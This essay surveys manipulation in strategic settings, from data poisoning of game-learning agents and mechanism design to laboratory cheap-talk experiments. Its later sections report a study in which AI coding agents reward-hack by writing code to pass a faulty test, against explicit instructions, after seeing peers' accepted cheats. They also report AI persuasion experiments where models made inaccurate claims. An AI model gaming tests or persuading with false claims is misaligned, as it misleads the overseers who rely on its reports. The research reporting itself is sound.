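People may even have reason to mislead software that acts for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies users who each report their preferences to a learning agent that plays for them. A user can gain by misreporting, because the agent then plays differently and the opponent's agent adapts. However, the paper finds a class of games in which, if both users misreport, they end up no better or worse off than if both had been truthful.

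### Poisoned data

A manipulator who isn't a player can alter the data from which the players learn the game. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) show in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* how to do this with the smallest change to the data when one player's gain is the other's loss. In one example, Ann and Bob learn rock-paper-scissors from five recorded rounds. To get both of them to play rock every time, the manipulator changes two of the results.

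| Ann's choice | Bob's choice | Ann's true payoff | Ann's payoff in the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Rock | Paper | −1 | 0.01 |
| Rock | Scissors | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | Rock | 1 | −0.01 |
| Scissors | Rock | −1 | −1 |

The data now imply that rock narrowly beats paper. If either player chooses rock, the other does strictly best by choosing rock too, so rock against rock is an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, such an equilibrium is always the only one, whatever the payoffs are in the four combinations missing from the data. In the true game's equilibrium, each player chooses all three options equally often. Players who have learned to always choose rock would lose every round to an outsider who chose paper.

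The two changes add up to 2.02 points. With more data, the manipulator has to alter more entries. In the paper's coin-matching experiments, the average total change rose from about 1 to about 99 as the data set grew a hundredfold. An earlier attack, in *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), could also steer players to an outcome that was not an equilibrium of the true game, but Wu and colleagues say it required data on every combination of actions.

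Poisoning changes what players believe about their own payoffs, so it may fail against people who already know what they want. McMahan and colleagues argue that a manipulator can more often fake its own payoffs, because opponents' preferences are rarely public.

Careful learners treat their estimates as ranges, so a manipulator must poison the data in a way that produces the same equilibrium for every set of payoffs within those ranges. Wu and colleagues show that this is always possible in a one-round game if the data cover the relevant combinations of actions and each reward is uncertain by no more than about a quarter of the largest possible reward. Greater uncertainty may protect the players, but the result doesn't guarantee it. The manipulator generally cannot make such learners settle on one particular mixed equilibrium, because even a tiny difference in payoffs changes the probabilities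 with which players should choose their actions.

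## The view that rules should not depend on beliefs

Most of the manipulation described so far works because a player has to predict what someone else will do. If Ann's best choice were the same whatever Bob did, nobody could gain by lying to her about his payoffs, his conduct or his beliefs. People who can choose the rules of an interaction could look for rules that give every player a best choice that doesn't depend on what the others do.

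Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules, called mechanisms, that lead self-interested players to the outcome a designer wants. Mechanisms include auctions and voting systems. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticized the field for assuming too much common knowledge. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarizes his point as a demand that a mechanism not rely on details that are common knowledge only within the model. An auction built around exact probabilities for each bidder's value may fail if the bidders assume different ones.

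### One lie in two auctions

Suppose Ann and Bob submit sealed bids for a painting worth 80 to Ann. Bob's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If Bob bids half his value, a bid of b (up to 50) from Ann wins with probability b/50, so her average profit is (80 − b) × b/50. Her best bid is therefore 40, which wins 80% of the time and earns her 32 on average.

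Now Bob spreads a story that the painting is worth at most 40 to him. Ann expects him to bid no more than 20, so she bids 20. He then bids slightly more than 20 whenever the painting is worth that much to him, so she wins only 20% of the time.

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. If Bob bids less than 80, Ann wants to win, and a bid of 80 wins. If he bids more than 80, winning would cost her more than the painting is worth to her, and a bid of 80 loses. So she should bid 80 whatever she has heard about him.

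| | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Ann knows the truth about Bob | Bids 40, makes 32 on average | Bids 80, makes 32 on average |
| Ann believes Bob's story | Bids 20, makes 12 on average | Bids 80, makes 32 on average |

Bidding 80 is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other players do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if acting on one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for everyone. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, notes that such rules also prevent waste, since spying on rivals brings no advantage. Bidders also gain nothing by misleading rivals, so they have no reason for the kind of spending that signal jamming provokes.

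### When others have relevant information

Dominant strategies are harder to provide when one player's information affects what the outcome is worth to another. Suppose Ann and Bob bid for drilling rights, and the rights are worth each bidder's own estimate plus half the other's. Each reports an estimate, and the bidder with the higher report wins and pays 1.5 times the lower report. If Ann's estimate is 60 and Bob truthfully reports his estimate, b, the rights are worth 60 + b/2 to her and cost 1.5b. She wants to win exactly when b is below 60, and she does if she reports 60.

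Truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium here, because the strategies remain best responses whatever the others' private information is. A rumour about how optimistic Bob's geologists are therefore can't change what Ann should report. But she has to trust Bob to report honestly. If his estimate is 20 and he reports 50, she wins and pays 75 for rights worth 70. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) likewise notes that this line of work drops the common prior but still assumes that players know each other's strategies. The first-price auction has no ex post equilibrium.

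In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked what a designer can achieve if the players might believe anything about each other. They found that, in a broad class of settings, a rule has a truthful equilibrium under all possible beliefs only if truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium. An ex post equilibrium is enough because a report that is best in every case is also best on average, whatever probabilities a player gives to the cases. Less obviously, a designer gains nothing by also asking players about their beliefs and adjusting the rules to their answers. The equivalence can fail when the players' payments must add up to zero.

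A game with a truthful equilibrium may also have untruthful ones. In the drilling auction, if Ann expects Bob to overstate his estimate by 10, she should understate hers by 5. If Bob expects that, he should overstate by only 2.5, so each round of reasoning brings the reports closer to the truth. If there were three bidders, each putting a weight of one half on each rival's estimate, and Ann expected both rivals to overstate by 10, she should understate by 10, and the errors would no longer shrink. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports a 2009 theorem by Bergemann and Morris in which the general test of whether a rule can exclude every untruthful outcome is whether such errors shrink. This test is much stricter than the condition for a truthful equilibrium to exist.

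### Playing for the worst case

Players can also reduce their dependence on beliefs without help from a designer. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) uses Aghassi and Bertsimas's (2006) concept of a robust game, in which players know only the range within which their payoffs lie. In a robust-optimization equilibrium, each player chooses a strategy that gives her the best worst-case payoff within that range, given the others' strategies.

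Suppose Ann expects Bob to choose Red in the Red–Blue game but doesn't know exactly what Red–Red pays. If it could pay anything from 850 to 1100, she chooses Red, since even 850 is more than the 800 she would get from Blue. If it could pay anything from 700 to 1100, she chooses Blue, since 700 is less than 800. She uses no probabilities that a manipulator could distort, but a manipulator now only has to convince her that Red–Red might pay 700, not that it does. If it really pays 1000, she gets 200 less by choosing Blue.

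Maximin play also drops the assumption that Ann knows what Bob will do. A maximin player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result across everything the others might do. Red could leave Ann with nothing, so she chooses Blue. In zero-sum games, this caution does not lower a player's expected payoff in equilibrium. In the coin-matching game, for example, showing heads half the time is both the maximin strategy and the equilibrium strategy.

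In other games, how much a player gives up by playing safe varies. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, calls the amount a player can guarantee herself her safety level. He reports Moshe Tennenholtz's result that in first-price auctions, the ratio between equilibrium payoffs and safety levels is at most e, or about 2.7. In the Red–Blue game, two maximin players both choose Blue and get 800 each instead of 1000, so a manipulator who wants that outcome doesn't have to say anything to them.

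### Repeated games in which players see different things

In many long-running relationships, each side has only private and unreliable evidence of what the other has done. For instance, firms that have agreed to keep prices high may be unable to see each other's discounts. Each then has to guess what the other has observed and how it will react. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) studies equilibria that make these guesses unnecessary. In a belief-free equilibrium, at every point in the game, each player's strategy for the rest of the game is optimal whatever the other player has observed.

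Suppose Ann and Bob repeat a prisoner's dilemma and value each round 90% as much as the one before. A player who cooperates gets 3 if the other cooperates and 0 if not, while a player who defects gets 4 if the other cooperates and 1 if not. After each round, Bob gets a private signal of what Ann did, which is right 90% of the time. He always cooperates after a signal that she cooperated, and cooperates 54% of the time after a signal that she defected.

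If Ann defects, she gains 1 immediately. Her defection also lowers the chance of a good signal from 90% to 10%, so Bob is 37 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the next round. That reduces her later payoff by 3 × 0.37 × 0.9, which is also 1. She is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round, whatever Bob has seen. If she uses the same strategy as Bob, they are in equilibrium and each cooperates about 93% of the time.

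A manipulator who tells Ann that Bob thinks she cheated won't change what is best for her. But the equilibrium is belief-free only with respect to what Bob has observed, and Ann must still be right about his strategy. If he cooperated after 60% of bad signals, a defection would reduce her later payoff by only 0.86, and she would do best to defect every time. Heller (2017), in *Instability of belief-free equilibria*, proves that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, because small changes in opponents' behaviour undo them. They are self-enforcing, but since players are indifferent, they have no incentive to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Ely and colleagues find that outside the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria usually can't support the full range of folk theorem payoffs, even when the signals are almost perfect.

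### Players who collude or behave unpredictably

In a large group, a manipulator may mislead or recruit a few people. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, define equilibria that withstand both. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members. It is t-immune if nothing that up to t players do can hurt the rest. A (k, t)-robust equilibrium keeps both properties when k players collude and t others behave arbitrarily. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out that a Nash equilibrium is only (1, 0)-robust.

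Resilience without immunity may be of little use. In an example from the slides *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, each member of a bargaining group gets 2 if they all stay. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody has left gets 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, but a manipulator who tricks one person into going home leaves everyone who stays with 0.

Secret sharing shows how a design can avoid relying on players' exact payoffs. Suppose several people each hold one share of a secret and need all the shares to reconstruct it. Learning it along with everyone else is worth 2 to each, learning it alone is worth 5, and not learning it is worth 0. If they simply exchanged shares, each would gain by holding back her own. Abraham and colleagues have them exchange shares over many rounds, some real and some dummies, and stop if anyone fails to send a share. If a round is real with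 probability α, holding back is worth 5α on average, so people send their shares as long as α is at most 0.4. But if learning the secret alone were worth 8, an α of 0.4 would be too high. When fewer than a third of the players can collude, the designer can instead build in enough redundancy for the others to recover the secret anyway. The protocol then works for any payoffs, as long as nobody prefers not to learn the secret.

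Players can use similar methods to replace a mediator, such as the one who told people whether to join the congested platform, by talking among themselves. Halpern summarizes how many deviating players such schemes can tolerate. With k colluders and t players who behave arbitrarily, the players can reproduce any robust equilibrium the mediator could bring about if there are more than 3(k + t) players in total, even without knowing each other's payoffs. For example, ten players can do this with one colluder and two players who behave arbitrarily. If a third behaves arbitrarily, they generally can't, even if they know each other's payoffs and can punish deviations, though they can approximate the equilibrium if every message reaches everyone.

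The limit of one third arises because a liar can tell different people different things. Suppose Bob tells Ann to attack, and Matt tells her that Bob told him to retreat. She can't work out whether Bob or Matt is lying. If messages carried digital signatures, Matt could show her what Bob sent him. With a trusted system for checking signatures, players can approximate the mediator whenever n is greater than k + t.

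The table compares what each concept requires a player to believe about the others.

| Concept | What a player must still believe |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | What the others will do |
| Robust-optimization equilibrium | What the others will do, with only a range for payoffs |
| Ex post equilibrium | That the others follow their strategies, whatever their private information |
| Belief-free equilibrium | That the others follow their strategies, whatever they have observed |
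| (k, t)-robust equilibrium | That at most k players collude and at most t behave arbitrarily |
| Dominant strategy or maximin play | Nothing |

### What such rules cannot do

Many decisions cannot have a rule of this kind. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that in any voting system where at least three candidates could win and no one voter alone decides the result, some preferences give a voter a reason to vote strategically. In Halpern's example, campaigners in 2000 urged Americans who preferred Ralph Nader to Al Gore and Gore to George W. Bush not to waste their votes on Nader. Whether such a voter should listen depends on how she thinks others will vote, so a false poll could change her vote. Some voting systems make it computationally hard to find a strategic vote that would help the voter, but this protects them less as computation gets cheaper.

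Ex post equilibrium is a weaker requirement than dominant strategies, but it also has an impossibility result. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) consider players who can make payments, whose information affects each other's values, and who each know more than a single number can express. For almost all such valuations, a rule without randomization has a truthful ex post equilibrium only if it chooses the same outcome whatever the players report. Any other rule would require different pieces of information to trade off against each other at the same rates for every player, which they show almost never happens. The result does not apply to the drilling auction because each bidder's information is a single estimate.

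Coordination games have no dominant strategy, but some of their equilibria require much weaker beliefs than others. Kalai and Kalai (2023), in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, measure this by an equilibrium's critical mass, the smallest number of players who must play their part before it is best for everybody to do so. The critical mass is 1 for a dominant-strategy equilibrium and equals the total number of players for an equilibrium that a single defector can undo.

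In their example, 100,000 citizens each decide whether to rebel. Those who don't rebel get 0. The government jails one randomly chosen rebel, who gets −1, and the other rebels get 2. A lone rebel is certain to go to jail, but with two rebels, each expects 0.5. Universal rebellion therefore has a critical mass of 2, while universal obedience has a critical mass of 100,000. A citizen who believes a rumour that one other person is rebelling will join in. If the government instead jails 100 rebels for a year, at a payoff of −365 each, rebellion is worthwhile only with at least 18,350 rebels, so a rumour would have to convince citizens that more than 18,000 others are rebelling.

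A designer who controls the payoffs can sometimes remove the coordination problem. Suppose the organizers of the Red–Blue game promise 850 to anyone who chooses Red while the other player chooses Blue. Red now pays 1000 or 850, compared with 800 for Blue, so Red is a dominant strategy. Both players choose Red, and the organizers never have to pay the 850. But the promise works only if Ann believes it, and a rumour that the organizers are short of money could make her choose Blue again.

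### Knowing one's payoffs and trusting the rules

Even a dominant strategy protects only players who know what they want and trust the rules. The rules of the second-price auction, for example, do not protect Ann from lies about the painting's value. If someone persuades her that it is a copy worth 20, she bids 20, and her average profit falls from 32 to 14. If she comes to believe it is worth 120, she always wins but sometimes pays more than it is worth to her, and her average profit is 30.

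She also has to trust the seller, who could open her envelope, see the bid of 80 and invent a rival bid of 79. If she expects this, she is effectively in a first-price auction, and Bob's story about his low value can influence her bid again. Li points out that bidders in online auctions may be unable to verify that the other bidders exist.

An organizer can also mislead players about whether honesty is their best strategy. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) gives two examples. The organizers of the system that matches new American doctors with hospitals once told applicants that they could do no better than report their true preferences, although the algorithm then in use favoured hospitals and gave some applicants a reason to misreport. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click.

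Advertisers could earn less by believing Google. Suppose a click is worth 10 to Ann, her rivals bid 8 and 2, the top position brings 100 clicks, and the next one brings 80. If Ann honestly bids 10, she wins the top position at 8 per click and makes a profit of 200. If she bids 5, she wins the next position at 2 per click and makes a profit of 640.

### Making the best choice obvious

People often fail to recognize a dominant strategy even when the rules are honest. A bidder who doesn't see that she should bid her value may rely instead on guesses about her rivals or on somebody's advice, and a manipulator can influence both.

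Li uses a stricter definition to explain part of the difficulty. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where a player could depart from it, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of following it. Bidding 80 in the sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bid of 85 might win the painting for 30, while a bid of 80 might lose, so Ann can't see that 80 is better without comparing the two bids against each possible rival bid.

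In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the price has reached 50, Ann gets nothing if she quits, and she can't do worse by staying until 80. Staying until 80 is therefore obviously dominant, although the two auctions are strategically equivalent.

Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Some groups played the sealed auction and others the ascending one. They then played versions with a random surcharge, a format nobody would know from experience. The groups also divided four cash prizes of known value. Players either submitted ranked lists, which a computer processed in order of priority, or took turns picking. The instructions gave no advice on how to play. In the auctions, Li measured the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone played the dominant strategy.

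| | Dominant strategy not obvious | Dominant strategy obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with surcharge, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize games with a wrong result | 36% | 7% |

The errors in the sealed auction were large compared with the roughly $4 that a winner who played correctly could expect to make. The errors in the prize games are perhaps more striking, because players knew exactly what each prize was worth and only had to list them in order. Their most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first. When Li ran the prize games once with stakes twelve times as high, players still made mistakes in 40% of the games with lists, compared with 8% of the games in which they took turns.

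The auction results don't completely isolate the effect of obviousness. Bidders in the ascending auction, unlike sealed bidders, could see how many rivals remained, which may have helped them. The prize games support Li's explanation in a very different setting, but there too, players who took turns could see which prizes were left.

Obvious mechanisms also require less trust. Li proves that they can produce exactly the outcomes an organizer can bring about when each player can check only the promises made to that player. In the ascending auction, a dishonest seller could invent rivals to push up the price, but Ann would still do best to stay in until it reached 80.

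Requiring honesty to be obviously dominant rules out still more procedures. Suppose three people each own a house and prefer both of the others' houses to their own. A standard procedure called top trading cycles finds the best swaps, and honesty is a dominant strategy in it. Li proves that no version of it makes honesty obviously dominant for three or more people. The first person to state a preference might name her favourite house and end up keeping her own, when naming her second choice might have got her that house instead.

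## Do people and AI agents discount messages as the theory assumes?

Players have to judge what others tell them unless a rule makes their beliefs irrelevant. The view that equilibrium survives manipulation assumes that players correct for a manipulator's known motives. Laboratory experiments can test this directly because the experimenter sets everyone's motives and tells the listener what they are.

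### Trust in cheap talk

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), 92 people, mostly undergraduates, played a game much like the budget example. In each round, one member of a pair took the manipulator's role and saw a secret number that was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. He sent his partner a message about it, and she then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. She earned most by matching the secret number, and he earned most if her choice exceeded it by an amount d. Both knew d, and nobody met the same partner twice.

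The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means one quantity tracks the other perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| d | Secret number and message: theory | Secret number and message: observed | Message and choice: theory | Message and choice: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
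| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, manipulators reveal less and listeners rely less on what they hear as interests diverge. But except in the first row, manipulators reveal more, and listeners trust them more, than the theory allows. When d is 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, so messages should carry no information and the listener should always choose 5. In fact, when manipulators reported a 5, the secret number averaged 3.25.

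This trust lowered listeners' scores only when interests were furthest apart. A listener who ignored every message and always chose 5 would average 71.6 points, whatever d was. The actual listeners averaged 83.7 when d was 2, but only 65.8 when d was 4. With d at 4, manipulators earned 36.9 points instead of the 29.5 they could expect from listeners who ignored them. These listeners knew the manipulator's exact motive and saw the secret number after every round. Yet Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning, even in a session that lasted 31 rounds.

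Cai and Wang attribute this to differences in how many steps ahead people think. Some manipulators told the truth, and some listeners believed them. At the next step, manipulators reported the number they wanted the listener to choose, and listeners subtracted d from the number they heard. Cai and Wang could place about three-quarters of the participants at some step in this sequence. A listener who subtracts 4 from an honest report ends up as wrong as one who believes an inflated report, so correcting for a manipulator's motives requires knowing how he acts on them as well as what they are.

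Later experiments mostly agree. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication in Taiwan, again found that messages revealed more than equilibrium predicts. It also reports that play came closer to equilibrium with three possible numbers than with five. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments give little or no support to Crawford and Sobel's prediction that manipulators reveal only an interval. Instead, manipulators add something to the truth, which lets an alert listener infer more than she could in equilibrium. But this extra honesty may fade. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two manipulators with private motives address the same listener, and the manipulators exaggerated more over time.

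### Trust in silence

A manipulator who cannot lie can still withhold information. Suppose a seller can either prove a product's quality, on a scale of 1 to 5, or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will prove it. Buyers can then infer that silence means 4 at best, so a seller with a 4 will prove that too, and the same reasoning repeats until only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak. If buyers discounted silence fully, withholding bad news would achieve nothing.

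*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Manipulators disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many listeners were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't heard. How much manipulators withheld depended strongly on how they expected listeners to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Repeated feedback made listeners more sceptical, which supports the theory's assumption where people often deal with the same kind of manipulator and later learn the truth, but less so where they decide only once.

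Shoppers make the same mistake. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, describe research by Alan Mathios on American salad dressings before nutrition labels became compulsory. Low-fat dressings carried labels, while many high-fat ones did not. Once the law required labels, sales of the fattiest dressings fell, so buyers had evidently not realised that a missing label often meant high fat.

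### The prosecutor's game in the laboratory

The prosecutor's influence over the judge depended on commitment. In the final version of the same paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested whether commitment matters as much as the theory implies. Their experiment involved 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The listener earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the manipulator earned $2 whenever the listener guessed red.

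Before the draw, the manipulator publicly announced a rule for what he would report for each colour of ball. The message then followed this rule with 20%, 80% or 100% probability, depending on the session. Otherwise it followed a rule he could privately revise after seeing the ball. In some sessions he could lie, and in others he could only conceal the colour.

Listeners took account of how binding the rule was. In the sessions where manipulators could lie, listeners who got a message reporting a red ball guessed red more often when the announced rule made red more likely than not than when it didn't. The difference was about 40 percentage points if the rule was fully binding, and about 6 points if it was binding only 20% of the time. This is good evidence that people discount messages when the experimenter spells out a manipulator's chance to cheat.

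The manipulators were further from the theory. The table shows how much information they sent, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses a perfect Bayesian would have made.

| | Rule binds 20% of the time | Rule binds 80% of the time | Rule always binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator can lie: theory | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Manipulator can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
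| Manipulator can only conceal: theory | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Manipulator can only conceal: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Commitment made messages more informative when manipulators could lie and less informative when they could only conceal, but the theory predicted larger effects in both cases. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some manipulators chose their announced rule as if it would not bind them. Among these manipulators, those who could lie announced that they would always report red, which gave listeners no information, and those who could only conceal announced rules that revealed everything. Human manipulators may therefore persuade much less than the theory allows, even when a trusted institution supplies their evidence.

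Listeners also responded less sharply than the judge. In a simpler test with 70 participants and a rule that was always binding, Fréchette and colleagues found that listeners guessed red only 57% of the time when red was the more likely colour, and 11% of the time when it was the less likely one. Most behaved as if they had a threshold, but only a quarter had a threshold within five percentage points of the Bayesian one. Two other experiments that the paper cites found that listeners sided with the manipulator only about half the time when the evidence left the chances exactly even. If judges did the same, the prosecutor's investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases instead of 60%. A manipulator did best against the listeners in the 70-participant test by being slightly more truthful than the theory recommends.

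Manipulators could also influence listeners through wording. When the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, listeners guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but only 38% of the time if it was "blue". A Bayesian would consider only how often the manipulator sends each message in each case, not what the message is called. The informed listener in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model is therefore harder to influence through wording than these listeners were, though easier to influence in another respect.

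### How far people reason about each other

The results on higher-order beliefs depend instead on players' ability to reason through many orders of belief. A doubt at the tenth order can undo an equilibrium only if players reason that far and expect others to do so.

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured how far people reason about each other's rationality. She used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on her own action and that of the next player round the ring. One player has a dominant action. The player before her can work out what to do by assuming that she is rational, and each player further back needs one more assumption. If the dominant player's payoffs change, only people who reason far enough round the ring should change what they do. Kneeland estimated that 93% of participants were rational, 71% were also confident that others were rational,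 44% were also confident that others shared that confidence, and 22% reasoned at least one level further. As the blog post *Identifying high-order rationality* points out, this means that at most 22% could have met the requirements of common knowledge of rationality, even in this simple setting.

These figures can be matched to the steps of the electronic mail game, with its original payoffs and one message in ten lost.

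| General | What the argument for holding requires | Share who could follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, no messages sent | He is rational | 93% |
| Ann, one message sent | She also believes that he is rational | 71% |
| Bob, one message sent | He also believes that she believes that he is rational | 44% |
| Ann, two messages sent | One further level of belief | 22% |

Beyond Ann's second message, the argument requires beliefs of the fourth order or higher. No more than 22% of such generals could follow it further, and we can't tell from Kneeland's figures how many of those would. This helps explain why real generals might well attack after enough messages. It also weakens the scheme that used private numbers to make firms invest. Limited reasoning protects players from some manipulation, and it means manipulators can't be sure of the result.

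The shares may fall short because people can't reason further or because they doubt that others do. A manipulator who reassured people that others are rational would lead the doubters to reason further, but not those who can't.

Lies about low orders of belief remain dangerous. To act on the earlier rumour that Bob thinks she has been told Blue pays 1200, Ann must be rational, believe that Bob is, and believe that he believes she is. Of Kneeland's participants, 44% reasoned deeply enough to do this, and 22% could have acted on a lie one order higher. But Ann should choose Blue whenever she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that Bob will. If the rumour reached both players and she expected even 22% of people to act on it, she should choose Blue even if she couldn't follow the argument herself. A minority who reason deeply could therefore lead everyone to abandon the equilibrium, if the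 others anticipate their reaction.

### Language models in the manipulator's role

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in Crawford and Sobel's game and collected 39,569 responses. Each model received a number between 0 and 1, a bias b and the payoff rule, then wrote a message to a listener. When b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium divides the range into only two intervals, so a model playing strategically would report little more than whether the number is low or high.

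Instead, the models typically added the bias to the truth. With b at 0.12, a model that saw 0.30 would report about 0.42. At that bias, their messages averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing about the number) to 1 (it reveals the number fully), compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. With no bias, they reported the exact truth. Telling them to maximize their own payoff, rather than stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

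Cai and Wang's second type of manipulator behaves this way. A listener who believes the report grants 0.42, which gives the model its highest payoff, but one who knows b subtracts 0.12 and recovers the truth, so the exaggeration gains the model nothing. The view that players discount manipulation therefore looks strong against this type of manipulator, as long as they know its bias.

The models' transparency does not reflect a lack of ability, however. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other models almost never did. With b at 0.01, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages. A manipulator who knows the theory could presumably tell a model the number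 of intervals. The listener in these tests was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, so the tests did not measure how well models discount the messages they receive.

### Agents that follow their peers

An AI agent may also change its behavior because of what other agents appear to be doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified and forbade writing code just to pass the test, which counted as reward hacking.

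Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
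| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Susceptibility to peers therefore varies by model, and a manipulator facing a mixed population cannot count on the same response from all of them.

These experiments test imitation rather than the ability to see through lies, since the cheats in the record really did pass the faulty test. They bear on manipulation because a manipulator can target beliefs about others' conduct, and in many of the experiments Vaid planted the record. The agents gained nothing from matching their teammates, so this wasn't a coordination game like Red–Blue. They may have inferred from the record that cheating was allowed, or simply learned from it how to cheat.

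Vaid found evidence for both explanations. When one sentence told lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalized the agent that cheated cut copying from 96% to 68%. Both results suggest that agents look for permission. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that they were learning a method from the example, and the example stays visible after a later correction. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

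To test whether cheating would spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Agents saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. Following the rule was therefore not dynamically stable on that problem, because the disturbance grew. The planted cheater may not explain all of the growth, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when the record was empty. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

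This kind of spread is simpler than the contagion in Kajii and Morris's examples, because Vaid's agents needed only a neighbour's code and no beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Limits on how deeply agents reason would therefore not protect them.

Messages affected these agents less uniformly than examples did. When the cheater posted a chat message endorsing its own approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. A warning from an honest agent reduced the number to 18. The agents seem to have sensibly discounted the cheater's message and heeded the honest agent's, although the endorsement may have added nothing to what they could already see in the code. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

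Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Anyone who can get a bad example past an automated check can easily mislead an agent that trusts the check over a teammate's objection.

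## How cheap and how strong is persuasion by AI?

Cai and Wang's listeners received a single number and Vaid's agents copied code, but most attempts to shape beliefs use arguments. A language model can now argue with someone for about five cents. A manipulator also has to get people's attention, and may need to hide the manipulation. Recent experiments, mostly on political topics, give some idea of what each of these requires.

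### What a single conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for one side. Conversations averaged nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns without losing pay. The table compares the average condition with an estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. Effects are measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

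| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the model's side | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of those claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

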